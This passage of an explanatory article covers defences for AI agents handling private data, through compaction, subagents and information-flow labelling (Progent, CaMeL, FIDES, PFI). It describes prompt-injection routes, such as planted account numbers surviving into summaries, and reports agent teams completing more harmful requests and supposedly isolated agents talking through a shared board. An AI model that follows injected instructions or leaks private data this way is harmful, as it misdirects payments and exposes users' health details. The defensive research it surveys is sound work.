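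Tirmazi and colleagues caution that they tested one service with one model on one kind of question. Their proof also covers only a single compaction. In a long session, each summary builds on the last, so a detail dropped from one summary stays out of later ones unless the agent finds it again, for example in a file.

### Residual memory

Dropped details can make it harder for agents to finish long tasks, and researchers are working on ways to keep them. *REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of memory to the summary. A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. REMORY inserts additional vectors, known as soft tokens, that don't correspond to any word. At each compaction, a separate neural network reads the conversation and the new summary and produces up to 4,096 soft tokens, which the harness places after the summary.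 At the next compaction, the network reads these soft tokens along with the newer messages, so information can pass from one compaction to the next.

The researchers trained the network in two stages while leaving the language model itself unchanged. The network first learned to compress a passage so that the model could repeat it word for word from the soft tokens. It then learned to supplement summaries. For each position in a response, let *p* be the model's probabilities for the next token when it has the full history, and *q* its probabilities when it has only the summary and the soft tokens. Training reduces the divergence between them,

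D(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ<sub>y</sub> *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)),

which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are equal.

REMORY trains the soft tokens to make an agent behave as if it still had the hospital's letter in its context, which is nearly the reverse of the unexposed-agent standard. With perfect training, Ana's assistant would write to her employer exactly as if the conversation had never been compacted, even if the summary didn't mention her illness.

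The training is far from perfect but works well enough to be attractive. On a test of recovering findings from a large set of documents and citing the right sources, the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 43.41 with all the documents in its context, 39.84 with only a summary, and 43.39 with a summary and soft tokens. The summary and soft tokens together took up 5.2% of the space of the full documents. Replacing the soft tokens with the same amount of extra summary text gave 39.78, so the soft tokens carried information that a longer summary did not. On AutomationBench, a set of office workflows, the same model's score rose from 35.5 to 45.3.

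Xia and colleagues did not test whether private facts survive in the soft tokens. This would be hard to check by inspection because the tokens contain no words to search for. In one of their case studies, an agent repaired a program after compaction, and they could not establish which of the details missing from the summary had come from the residual memory. To check for Ana's diagnosis, someone would have to question the agent or compare its letters with those of an agent that had never seen the diagnosis.

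### When a summary passes for the user's request

Compaction can also obscure who said what, which matters for Ana because some safeguards depend on that information. One of them, Progent, protects agents against prompt injection. Before any tool runs, a language model called the policy generator reads the user's request and writes a policy that lists the tools the agent may use and restricts their inputs. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the policy. If Ana asks for a letter to Ms Keller, the policy might allow one email to Ms Keller's address, so an instruction hidden in a web page could not redirect it.

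Progent treats the latest user message as the user's request, but Fei and colleagues found that compaction can put a summary there instead. They recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex when it compacted locally, and every time the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and OpenHands, are coded to do the same. A summary contains text from the user, from documents and possibly from an attacker, and Progent's policy generator treats all of it as the user's request.

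A controlled comparison on banking tasks confirms that the summary's position causes the problem. When the summary stood in the place of the user's request, the new policy included the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs. When the same summaries appeared as tool results, the policy did not change in any of 28 runs. In a larger test with a small summarising model, attacks that Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded in 31 of 100 cases after it, compared with 33 without any protection.

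Better summarising models help against some attacks. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, marked planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. The policy generator then usually left out that account or address. But the models rarely marked an account number that appeared as ordinary information, without an instruction.

The most worrying experiment used such plain information against a user who had been clear. The user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from the attacker and gave a different account number. The harness then compacted the conversation into a summary, and the user asked the agent to pay the month's rent. When GPT-4o generated the policy from these summaries, the policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). With the newer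 GPT-5.5 and the same summaries, it did so in 189 of 320 (59%). When the policy generator read the user's own messages instead, neither model allowed the payment in any of 80 cases. An agent running on GPT-5.4-mini went on to make the wrong payment in 33 of 80 trials.

Ana's case has the same structure. She gives Ms Keller's address, a page on leave rules lists another, and the summary records both side by side. After compaction, the policy may allow the assistant to write to either address. A stranger could then receive a letter that already reveals more than it should.

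Progent's own integrations write the policy once, at the start of the session, so no later summary can influence it. The researchers instead had Progent write a new policy for every request, because the agent completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with the fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 with the new ones. A developer who can accept fewer completed tasks can avoid this particular failure by keeping the policy fixed.

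### Two limits on what a checker can do

If the summary omits the attacker's account number, the policy generator can include it only by guessing. Fei and colleagues put a bound on the chance of this. A policy of at most *L* characters contains at most *L*<sup>2</sup> different strings. The unpredictability of the number is its min-entropy *h*, which means that the best single guess is right with probability 2<sup>−*h*</sup>. The chance that any of the strings matches is therefore at most

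*L*<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>−*h*</sup>.

For a policy of 2,000 characters and a min-entropy of 40 bits, the bound is about 4 in a million (4 million divided by about 1.1 trillion). It assumes that the attacker chose the number independently of the generator and that the number appears nowhere in the list of tools. In the experiments, 918 summaries dropped the attacker's identifier, and none of the resulting policies contained it.

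The same argument applies to a letter that a model writes from a summary. But dropping the word "lymphoma" from the summary protects Ana much less than dropping an account number, because a diagnosis is far easier to guess. Suppose someone who read the rest of the summary could guess her illness correctly one time in 100. For a letter of 2,000 characters, the bound is then 4 million divided by 100, or 40,000. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this bound provides no guarantee.

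Omitting information from a summary also doesn't stop an agent from reading it again at the source. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries without the attacker's account, 78 still allowed a payment to that account because they didn't restrict the recipient. When the researchers ran an agent under such policies, it made the attacker's payment in 26 of 80 trials, each time after rereading the planted item. Ana's assistant could likewise recover her diagnosis by reopening the hospital's letter.

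The other bound concerns information that the summary keeps. Imagine a checker that sees only text, with nothing else to show who wrote which part. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that it accepts a genuine record and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it accepts the attacker's imitation. Then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>),

where the right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. If the distance is 0.1 and the checker accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of the forged ones. If an attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the distance is zero and the checker accepts both equally often. Some checker always reaches the bound, so it cannot be tightened.

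This explains why the newer models caught planted instructions but missed planted data. Genuine bank records don't contain instructions to a language model, so a planted instruction stands out. But a false account number in a notice looks just like a true one, and neither a better summarising prompt nor a stronger model can change that.

### Carrying the user's own words across

Fei and colleagues therefore give the policy generator and the agent different texts. The agent still reads the summary. The generator reads only what the user typed, and a component called the gate makes sure of this in three steps:

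1. When a message arrives from the user, the harness attaches a tag computed from the message and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for a different message.
2. At compaction, trusted software copies all tagged messages word for word and adds another tag to the complete list in its original order.
3. Before the generator writes a policy, the gate checks the tags, the order and whether any message is missing. If a check fails, the generator receives nothing and the agent may not call any tool.

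The checks on order and completeness stop an attacker who can alter the session's files from replaying an old request from Ana or leaving out the message in which she cancelled one. Tags on single messages would miss both attacks. The attacker can still block the agent but can't influence what the policy permits.

The researchers tested the gate on 40 attacked episodes from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks. When the summary replaced the user's request and there was no gate, 18 of the 40 policies named the attacker and seven attacks succeeded. With the gate, no policy named the attacker, and no attack succeeded when the agent read the summary. A few policies still allowed the attacker's action because the user had not specified a recipient. The agent completed 19 of the 40 user tasks when the harness supplied the summary as a tool result. It completed 26 when it worked from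 the user's messages alone, almost as many as the 27 it completed without compaction, but one attack succeeded.

Simply moving the summary out of the user's position did about as well in these episodes, with no successful attacks and 18 completed tasks. But it fails in the rent example, where the generator left the recipient open every time because it received only the request to pay the rent, not the earlier message with the landlord's account.

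OpenAI has made a similar change to Guardian, the component of Codex that reviews risky actions. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated summaries as the assistant's words. In a test with altered summaries, the earlier version approved 5 of the attacker's 33 actions and the new version approved none. Fei and colleagues built their own version of this rule. It matched the gate while messages stayed within one running program, but it let replayed messages through when they came from a file that the agent could edit.

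No commercial product uses the gate yet, and it protects only what the user states. If Ana writes "send it to the address on the leave page", she hasn't given the generator an address to rely on, so the policy is only as safe as that page.

It also conflicts with forgetting, because the gate preserves every message Ana typed. If she mentioned her diagnosis in one of them, the policy generator will receive it for the rest of the session. If the harness deleted that message, the list would be incomplete and the assistant could not use any tools. Ana would have to start a new session, which begins with an empty list.

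## Fresh contexts for separate subtasks: subagents

Starting a new session keeps the diagnosis out of the next task, but Ana has to remember to do it and explain the new task from scratch. An agent, called the orchestrator, can do something similar without her help by giving part of its work to a subagent, which has its own context and returns a result. If one subagent reads the hospital's letter and files the claim while another writes to Ana's employer, the second subagent never has the diagnosis in its context.

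### How an orchestrator starts a subagent

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes the procedure for agents built on Claude Code. The orchestrator calls a tool named Agent with a prompt it has written. The harness then creates a new context containing that prompt, the subagent's own instructions, its list of tools and usually the project's file of standing instructions, but not the orchestrator's conversation or tool results. The subagent runs its own loop and may open dozens of files, but the harness passes only its final message back to the orchestrator.

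Several settings can undo this separation. A subagent can be a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Recent versions of Claude Code let the model start forks unless the developer forbids it, so an orchestrator that had read the hospital's letter could pass all of it to the subagent writing to Ana's employer. A subagent also gets every tool available to subagents unless the developer lists the ones it may use, so that subagent might open the hospital's letter itself.

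A subagent's context also remains after its work is done. The harness stores the transcript in a separate file, and the orchestrator can later resume the subagent with its full history. Anthropic lets developers give a subagent a memory directory that lasts across conversations. If a subagent kept notes on Ana's claim in that directory, it would read them again the next time it ran.

### What the orchestrator must not see

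The two subagents in Ana's case don't communicate directly, but information can still pass between them through the orchestrator. Anthropic describes a chain of subagents in which each one returns its result to the orchestrator, which passes "relevant context" to the next. Suppose the claims subagent reports, "I have filed the claim for Ana's lymphoma treatment." The orchestrator might then tell the letter-writing subagent, "Write a tactful letter to Ms Keller about Ana's leave during her treatment." The letter-writing subagent never receives the diagnosis, but the words "tactful" and "treatment" make it more likely to write a letter that suggests Ana is ill.

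The separation works only if the orchestrator doesn't receive the hospital's letter, the completed claim or the claims subagent's account of its work. It needs only a report of whether the claim went through. Ana can also break the separation by typing "file the claim for my lymphoma", because the orchestrator reads her message. In Claude Code, addressing a subagent by name doesn't avoid this, because the full message still goes to the orchestrator, which writes the subagent's prompt.

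The orchestrator can keep the medical file from influencing the letter's prompt by starting the letter-writing subagent before the claims subagent returns anything. This works only if the letter needs nothing from the claim. If Ana doesn't know the dates of her leave and the letter has to take them from her doctor's certificate, some part of the system must choose which facts to pass on, which is the problem AirGapAgent addresses.

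Adding agents doesn't by itself create compartments. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* reports a test of the same 485 scenarios with different arrangements of agents. The larger arrangements added agents to the original two, and the added agents weren't authorised to receive a protected value, such as a diagnosis or an account number. With one coordinator and six workers, the value reached at least one added agent in 35.3% of scenarios, although nobody was attacking the system. With seven agents in a two-level hierarchy, the figure was 49.9%. These results come from Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, in a single software framework, and the choice of framework alone changed leakage by a factor of up to 150. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often Ana's assistant would leak, but they show that ordinary delegation can spread a secret.

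As with tool calls, checking only the finished letter would miss much of this spread. In *AgentLeak*, messages between agents leaked sensitive data in 68.8% of cases and final outputs did in 27.2%. Checking only the final outputs missed 41.7% of the violations.

It is less clear how often hints like "tactful" reveal a secret. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* also tested whether a reader could work out protected values from messages that did not state them, taken one at a time, in pairs, or by pooling what two agents had received. It checked about 179,000 cases and confirmed none. In InferPriv, by contrast, a second model guessed sensitive facts from replies that avoided naming them. Part of the difference may be that the protected values in the first study included account numbers and names, which are harder to guess from tone or small details than a diagnosis.

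### How much an answer can carry

The message that a subagent returns is a channel, and its capacity limits what the orchestrator can learn from it. If the subagent must choose one of *M* possible messages, the message carries at most

*C* = log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits.

A yes-or-no answer has two possible values, so it can carry at most 1 bit. A message of 200 freely chosen tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000<sup>200</sup> possible values, so it can carry up to 200 × log<sub>2</sub> 100,000, or about 3,300 bits.

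| What the claims subagent may return | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| "Filed", "rejected" or "Ana must sign" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A number of weeks from 1 to 52 | 52 | 5.7 bits |
| A date within the next 365 days | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| 200 free tokens | 100,000<sup>200</sup> | about 3,300 bits |

Naming one illness out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the free message has room for more than 300 such names. Ordinary prose uses only a small part of this capacity because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. The full capacity still matters if a prompt injection has taken over the subagent, since an attacker could use any encoding that fits.

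A small set of possible answers also limits how much anyone can improve a guess at the diagnosis. Suppose Ana's manager has at best a probability *p* of guessing it correctly before receiving anything influenced by the claims subagent's answer. Afterwards, the probability is at most *M* × *p*. This is because the manager could have picked one of the *M* possible answers at random and guessed as if it were the real one. The pick would be right one time in *M*, so this strategy would succeed at least 1/*M* as often as guessing with the real answer, and its chance of success can't exceed *p*. If *p* is 1 in 100, a yes-or-no answer can raise it to at most 2 in 100. For 200 free tokens, *M* is so large that the formula gives no useful limit.

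The bound is weak when someone already suspects the illness. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana has lymphoma, a truthful one-bit answer to "Does Ana have lymphoma?" tells the manager whether she has it. The harness therefore has to set both the question and the possible answers in advance. Questions that ask for confirmation seem especially risky. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of turns that asked them to confirm something, and in at most 2.7% of turns of any other kind.

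Capacities also add up, so the harness has to limit the number of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one illness from 1,024. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a chain of agents can leak a lot even if each agent stays within its own privacy limit. It proposes training the agents so that their intermediate messages carry less information about the private data.

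### Why fixed formats help

Ordinary software can enforce a fixed format. If the claims subagent may return only "filed", "rejected" or "Ana must sign", the harness can discard any other message without having to understand it or judge whether it is sensitive. The format also blocks prompt injection by this route, since the subagent can't pass on an instruction hidden in a medical document.

Free text needs a filter that recognises the secret, which is much harder. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* introduces one called RECONS, which looks for protected values in each message and checks whether the recipient may have them. It reduced the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25% while keeping 94.1% of the permitted disclosures. Redacting every detected value for every recipient gave about the same protection but kept only 20.5% of the permitted disclosures. The detector missed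 the value in 95.5% of the unauthorised disclosures that got past RECONS, so better rules about recipients would have prevented few of them.

Telling a subagent to answer only yes or no doesn't guarantee that it will, so the harness needs to check the reply. Claude Code scans each final report for text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions permission settings, but it never removes or rewords the subagent's text. The harness also needs to check any output returned after an error. If a service failure stops a background subagent, Claude Code includes the subagent's last output in the message to the orchestrator so that no work is lost. A claims subagent interrupted halfway could therefore send back a sentence about chemotherapy where the developer expected one word.

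Information can also leave a subagent by routes other than its answer. A file in a shared folder can carry the whole claim form, and even the time a subagent takes can reveal something about the documents it read. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated outside the intended channels, through a shared message board. Developers can track data through files and tools with systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which label the data.

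### HyMem: separate contexts for better performance

*HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also separates contexts, but to keep the agent from losing track of its plan as search results and failed attempts pile up during a long task. It keeps the plan in one context and gives each search to an executor, a subagent with a new context. The executor returns its findings, the evidence and sources for them, a status and any remaining gaps, and HyMem then discards the executor's context. Harder questions go to a separate reasoning context, which returns a conclusion with supporting facts and a confidence score.

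The researchers describe the intended boundary as

*I*(*C*<sub>t+1</sub>; *X*<sub>t</sub> | *R*<sub>t</sub>) ≈ 0.

Here *X*<sub>t</sub> is the executor's raw material, *R*<sub>t</sub> is the message the executor returns, and *C*<sub>t+1</sub> is the planner's next context. *I* is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that the planner's context reveals about the raw material beyond what the returned message does. HyMem relies on the rule that only the returned message enters the planner's history, and doesn't calculate or minimise *I*.

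This condition does not limit what the message can contain. If the executor returned "Ana has lymphoma", the planner would have the diagnosis and the equation could still hold exactly. HyMem's returns have named fields, but these contain free text, and the software that condenses search results is supposed to preserve names, dates and numbers. That makes sense for research, but in Ana's case it would preserve much of what her employer should not learn.

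Information can also pass between subagents through HyMem's memory. A model periodically rewrites the agent's memories, using inputs that include both the executors' histories and the messages they returned. One of these memories records which searches worked and which failed, and HyMem gives it to every new executor. After the claim, this memory could contain a query such as "insurance form for lymphoma treatment", which the subagent writing to Ana's employer would then receive.

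HyMem improves performance with a strong model. With DeepSeek-V4, it answered 66.7% of questions correctly on GAIA, a test for general assistants, compared with 56.6% for an ordinary agent loop in a single context and 60.6% for the best rival method. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, it scored 61.3%, compared with 56.6% for the ordinary loop. Most of that gain came from the hardest questions, where accuracy rose from 14% to 30%. Accuracy on the easy questions fell from 94% to 90%.

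HyMem raised the smaller Qwen3-32B's score on GAIA from 11.8% to 33.0% but lowered it on BrowseComp-Plus from 32.0% to 25.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains depend on how well a model follows the required formats. With DeepSeek-V4, removing the separate reasoning context lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score by 5 percentage points, and removing the memories lowered it by 9. So a developer who deleted HyMem's memories to protect Ana would reduce its performance.

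### A harmful purpose can go unnoticed

A subagent that receives only its own piece of a task may be unable to tell what the whole task is for. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* by giving harmful requests to single agents and to teams built on the same model. The requests came from three existing benchmarks, covering web browsing, programming and desktop computer use. The researchers recorded whether an agent refused during planning, refused later, took some harmful steps or finished the task.

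A single agent based on GPT-4o refused 75% of the browsing requests during planning and completed 10%. An orchestrator with two specialised subagents refused 40% during planning, and the team completed 38%. Teams with three and four specialists completed 27% and 31%. All three teams did slightly better than the single agent on harmless tasks, so a developer who tested only for usefulness would have chosen a more dangerous design.

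Delegation did not always increase the danger. An orchestrator with one general subagent completed 5% of the harmful browsing requests, half the single agent's rate. In programming, every team completed more harmful requests than the single agent, which completed 9.4%. A chain in which each agent received the previous one's output completed 42.5%. The differences on desktop tasks were small and may be due to chance, since there were only 44 harmful requests.

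Hagag and colleagues think that splitting a task hides its purpose from the subagents, while the orchestrator divides up the work without judging whether it is harmful. Some of their results support this. When agents worked as equals and each knew the full goal, they completed 7% of the harmful browsing requests, though they also completed fewer of the harmless tasks. Giving the specialists a shared record of everyone's actions and reasoning didn't lower the completion rate for harmful requests, which went from 31% to 33%, so knowing the goal may matter more than knowing what the other agents have done. But missing information can't explain why the orchestrator, which had the whole request, refused less often when it had specialists.

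Newer models with stronger safety training resisted much better. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browsing requests however the researchers divided the roles, and none of the programming ones. Qwen3-VL, an open model, completed 9% alone and 40% with two specialists. The experiments tested only requests from malicious users, so they don't show how a divided agent would respond to a prompt injection.

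This suggests that the orchestrator in Ana's assistant should tell the letter-writing subagent that she is asking her employer for sick leave, but not what her diagnosis is. Some checks, however, need private information. For example, a dishonest user might ask for nine weeks of leave with a certificate for only two. The letter-writing subagent can't notice the mismatch, but the harness can ask the subagent with the medical file whether the certificate covers the requested dates and accept only a yes or a no.

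## Tracking where data may go: CaMeL and FIDES

Separate contexts are not enough when one task needs data from another, as when the letter to Ana's employer must give dates that only the hospital's letter contains. Several systems therefore label each value with where it came from or who may read it, and ordinary software checks the label before the agent sends anything. Researchers developed these systems mainly to defend against prompt injection, so their designs start by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

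### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to run, but never reads emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads those but has no tools, so an instruction hidden in a web page can corrupt its answer but cannot make it send an email. Ordinary software, the controller, connects the two. If Ana asks for a summary of the hospital's letter, they proceed as follows:

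1. The privileged model asks the controller to open the letter and store it under the name $VAR1.
2. The controller does so, but gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the real text in place of the name and passes it to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2, and the privileged model tells it to show $VAR2 to Ana.

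The privileged model can thus arrange work on the diagnosis without the diagnosis being in its context. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model, much as a harness can check a subagent's one-word report.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also trick the user into copying private text to the wrong place.

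The pattern has another weakness, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It protects the choice of actions but not the data that the actions use. Suppose Ana writes, "Send my leave request to the address on the leave page." The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and then send the request. But the quarantined model has to read the address from the page, and anyone who can edit the page can make the model return a different one. The request then goes to a stranger, even though the plan hasn't changed.

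### CaMeL: the request becomes a program

The same paper presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that adds this missing protection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model translates the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For Ana, a simplified program might be:

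```
letter = read_file("hospital letter")
dates = ask_quarantined_model("When will Ana be absent?", letter)
send_email(recipient="Ms Keller",
           body="Ana requests sick leave: " + dates)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values come from which others. Because `dates` comes from `letter`, it inherits the letter's tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities. The tags record a value's sources and the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before a tool runs, a short Python function called a policy receives the tool's name, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for `send_email` might require that Ms Keller be allowed to read everything in the body. If she isn't, the interpreter can refuse the call or ask Ana.

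The privileged model writes the program before the interpreter opens any document, so an instruction hidden in a document cannot add a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

The design can also keep the diagnosis from the company that runs the planning model. Reading a document is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on Ana's computer. The large planning model in the cloud would then receive only what she types.

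### FIDES: labels and hidden variables

Microsoft's FIDES also uses two models, but its planner chooses each tool call after the previous one finishes, instead of writing a complete program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Information-flow control is a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data and restricts where labelled data may go.

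A label in FIDES has two parts. The integrity part marks data as untrusted if an attacker could have tampered with it, and as trusted otherwise. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read the data. If a value *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

so only people who may read both *x* and *y* may read *z*. The new value is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are. FIDES can't determine which parts of its input a language model used, so it gives every output the combined label of everything the model received.

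With this rule alone, one untrusted email in the planner's context would make all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding such data from the planner. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the planner's context has, the software stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can have the quarantined model answer a question about the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable with the combined label. The planner can also read a variable itself, but then the contents enter its context, and the context takes on their label.

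Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- **Consequential actions:** the call may go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** a message may go out only if all its recipients are among its permitted readers, or recipients ⊆ readers(message).

### From the hospital's letter to a blocked email

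Suppose Ana asks the assistant to fill in her employer's leave form using the hospital's letter and email it to Ms Keller. The hospital emailed the letter to Ana, so its readers are Ana and the hospital. Ana has also added the insurer as a reader so that it can process her claim. The table shows how the labels move through FIDES.

| Step | Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | The request, in the planner's context | Yes | Anyone |
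| The harness opens the hospital's letter | A variable, *letter* | No | Ana, the hospital, the insurer |
| The harness opens the leave form | A variable, *form* | No | Ana, Ms Keller |
| The quarantined model fills in the form from the letter | A variable, *draft* | No | Ana |
| The planner asks to email *draft* to Ms Keller | The call itself | Yes | Anyone |
| The software checks the email's body | The contents of *draft* | No | Ana |

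Only Ana is permitted to read both documents, so only she is permitted to read the draft. Ms Keller is not, so the software blocks the email under the confidentiality rule. The same rule would let the assistant send the hospital's letter to the insurer. The label covers everything the quarantined model wrote after reading the letter, so nobody has to search the draft for "lymphoma" or recognise what its references to crowded rooms and third Mondays suggest.

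FIDES reports the block to the planner, which can then try something else. The diagnosis is still hidden from the planner. If it writes a short request for leave using only Ana's own words, the email contains nothing from the hospital's letter and passes the check. The email should be close to what an unexposed agent would write.

But that email would lack the dates. The label on *draft* is too coarse to distinguish a harmless date from the name of an illness. Costa and colleagues suggest restricting the quarantined model's answer to a type, such as yes-or-no or a choice from a list, and recording that type in the label. A policy could then release a number of weeks from 1 to 52 but still block free text. The version they tested lacked this feature. Someone would also have to decide whether the employer should know the number of weeks, which depends on social rules about disclosure that the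 labels do not contain.

In the published tests, the blocked email would have been sent. Costa and colleagues gave the email tool a permissive policy, which allows a message if its recipients may read it or if the planner decided to send it in a trusted context. They reason that a disclosure is probably intentional if no attacker could have influenced the decision to make it. Ana meant to email Ms Keller, but not to include her diagnosis. The permissive policy also ignores whether the body is trusted, so a hidden line in the leave form could tell the quarantined model to state the reason for the absence, and the email would still pass. A stricter policy, which requires both permitted recipients and a trusted context, would block the email, but the researchers used it for only one tool, which adds participants to calendar events.

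Another gap is that FIDES, by default, labels Ana's own messages as trusted and readable by anyone. If she types "file the claim for my lymphoma", that label allows the planner to send the word "lymphoma" to Ms Keller. To prevent this, the developer would have to give her messages a stricter label.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these researchers use, simulates four settings: an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Testers plant the attacker's instructions in data that the agent reads during a user's task, then record whether the agent finishes the task and whether the attacker achieves the goal.

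With GPT-4o and no policy checks, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks, after Costa and colleagues had corrected the benchmark's misjudgements by hand. FIDES without policy checks fell for 21, because its planner could still inspect untrusted variables and then act on them. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. But the checks also stopped legitimate work, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

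| Agent, running on GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, labels and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent's score on Slack fell from 93.3% to 20.0% because labels spread until very little was permitted. Almost any Slack task begins with reading other people's messages, and after that the agent's whole context is untrusted. Hidden variables recover part of the loss. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With the reasoning model o1, its travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

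Many of the remaining failures on banking tasks are intentional. Some tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons hide the main benefit of labels. In practice, an agent without them has to ask a person before every consequential action. GitHub's Copilot, for example, reads files on its own when it works in a code editor but asks before it runs other tools. The researchers therefore counted approvals. They also built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and can avoid forbidden steps. With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were:

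| Agent, running on GPT-5 | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with any number of approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The approval counts are averages over repeated runs. Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it can ask the user to vouch for a document. If a trustworthy email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once instead of approving each of the ten actions.

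Kolluri and colleagues considered a similar shortcut for secrets, in which the user would release a private document for general use. They rejected it because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. Ana would therefore approve each email that needs her consent. This suits her case, because a general release of the hospital's letter for the claim would also allow its use in the letter to Ms Keller.

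The counts assume that people approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. Willison doubts this, because users who face many such requests learn to click "OK" without reading. Cutting the requests from 52 to seven should help, but Ana would still have to notice the sentence about crowded rooms in a letter she is hurrying to send.

Labels make agents more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent with labels cost 0.4 to 1.1 US cents per task, depending on the setting. FIDES cost 1.5 to 3.3 cents and Prudentia 3.9 to 6.3, because both use longer instructions and extra model calls. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs. Even 6.3 cents is a small amount to spend on handling a letter that contains a diagnosis.

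The evidence on CaMeL is less detailed. In a passage Willison quotes, its developers claim that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Kolluri and colleagues report that systems of this type complete up to 30% fewer tasks on the benchmark than agents without such guarantees. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a task in which the quarantined model reads ten emails could take more than ten seconds. The time estimate is based on GPT-4's response times, so it may not hold for current models.

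### Prompt Flow Integrity: trust without secrecy

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) presents a related system called PFI. A trusted agent handles the user's request and refers to untrusted data only by an identifier, such as #DATA0. An untrusted agent reads the data. It may use some tools, but with a separate access token that grants no access by default. A developer can extend the token's access to public resources such as web search. Before the trusted agent uses untrusted data in a sensitive action or follows instructions found in that data, PFI shows the user the data and its origin and asks for permission.

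On AgentDojo, PFI raised the share of tasks that agents completed securely from 27.84% to 55.67% and reduced successful attacks to zero. PFI was built to stop attackers from gaining a user's privileges, and its rules depend on whether data is trustworthy. But trustworthy data can be secret, and an agent can leak it without any attacker being involved. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user has marked a personal calendar as trusted and asks the agent to send the schedule to a colleague, and PFI sends it without an alert. If Ana had marked her hospital's messages as trusted, PFI could likewise send her diagnosis to Ms Keller without asking.

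### Wrong labels and late checks

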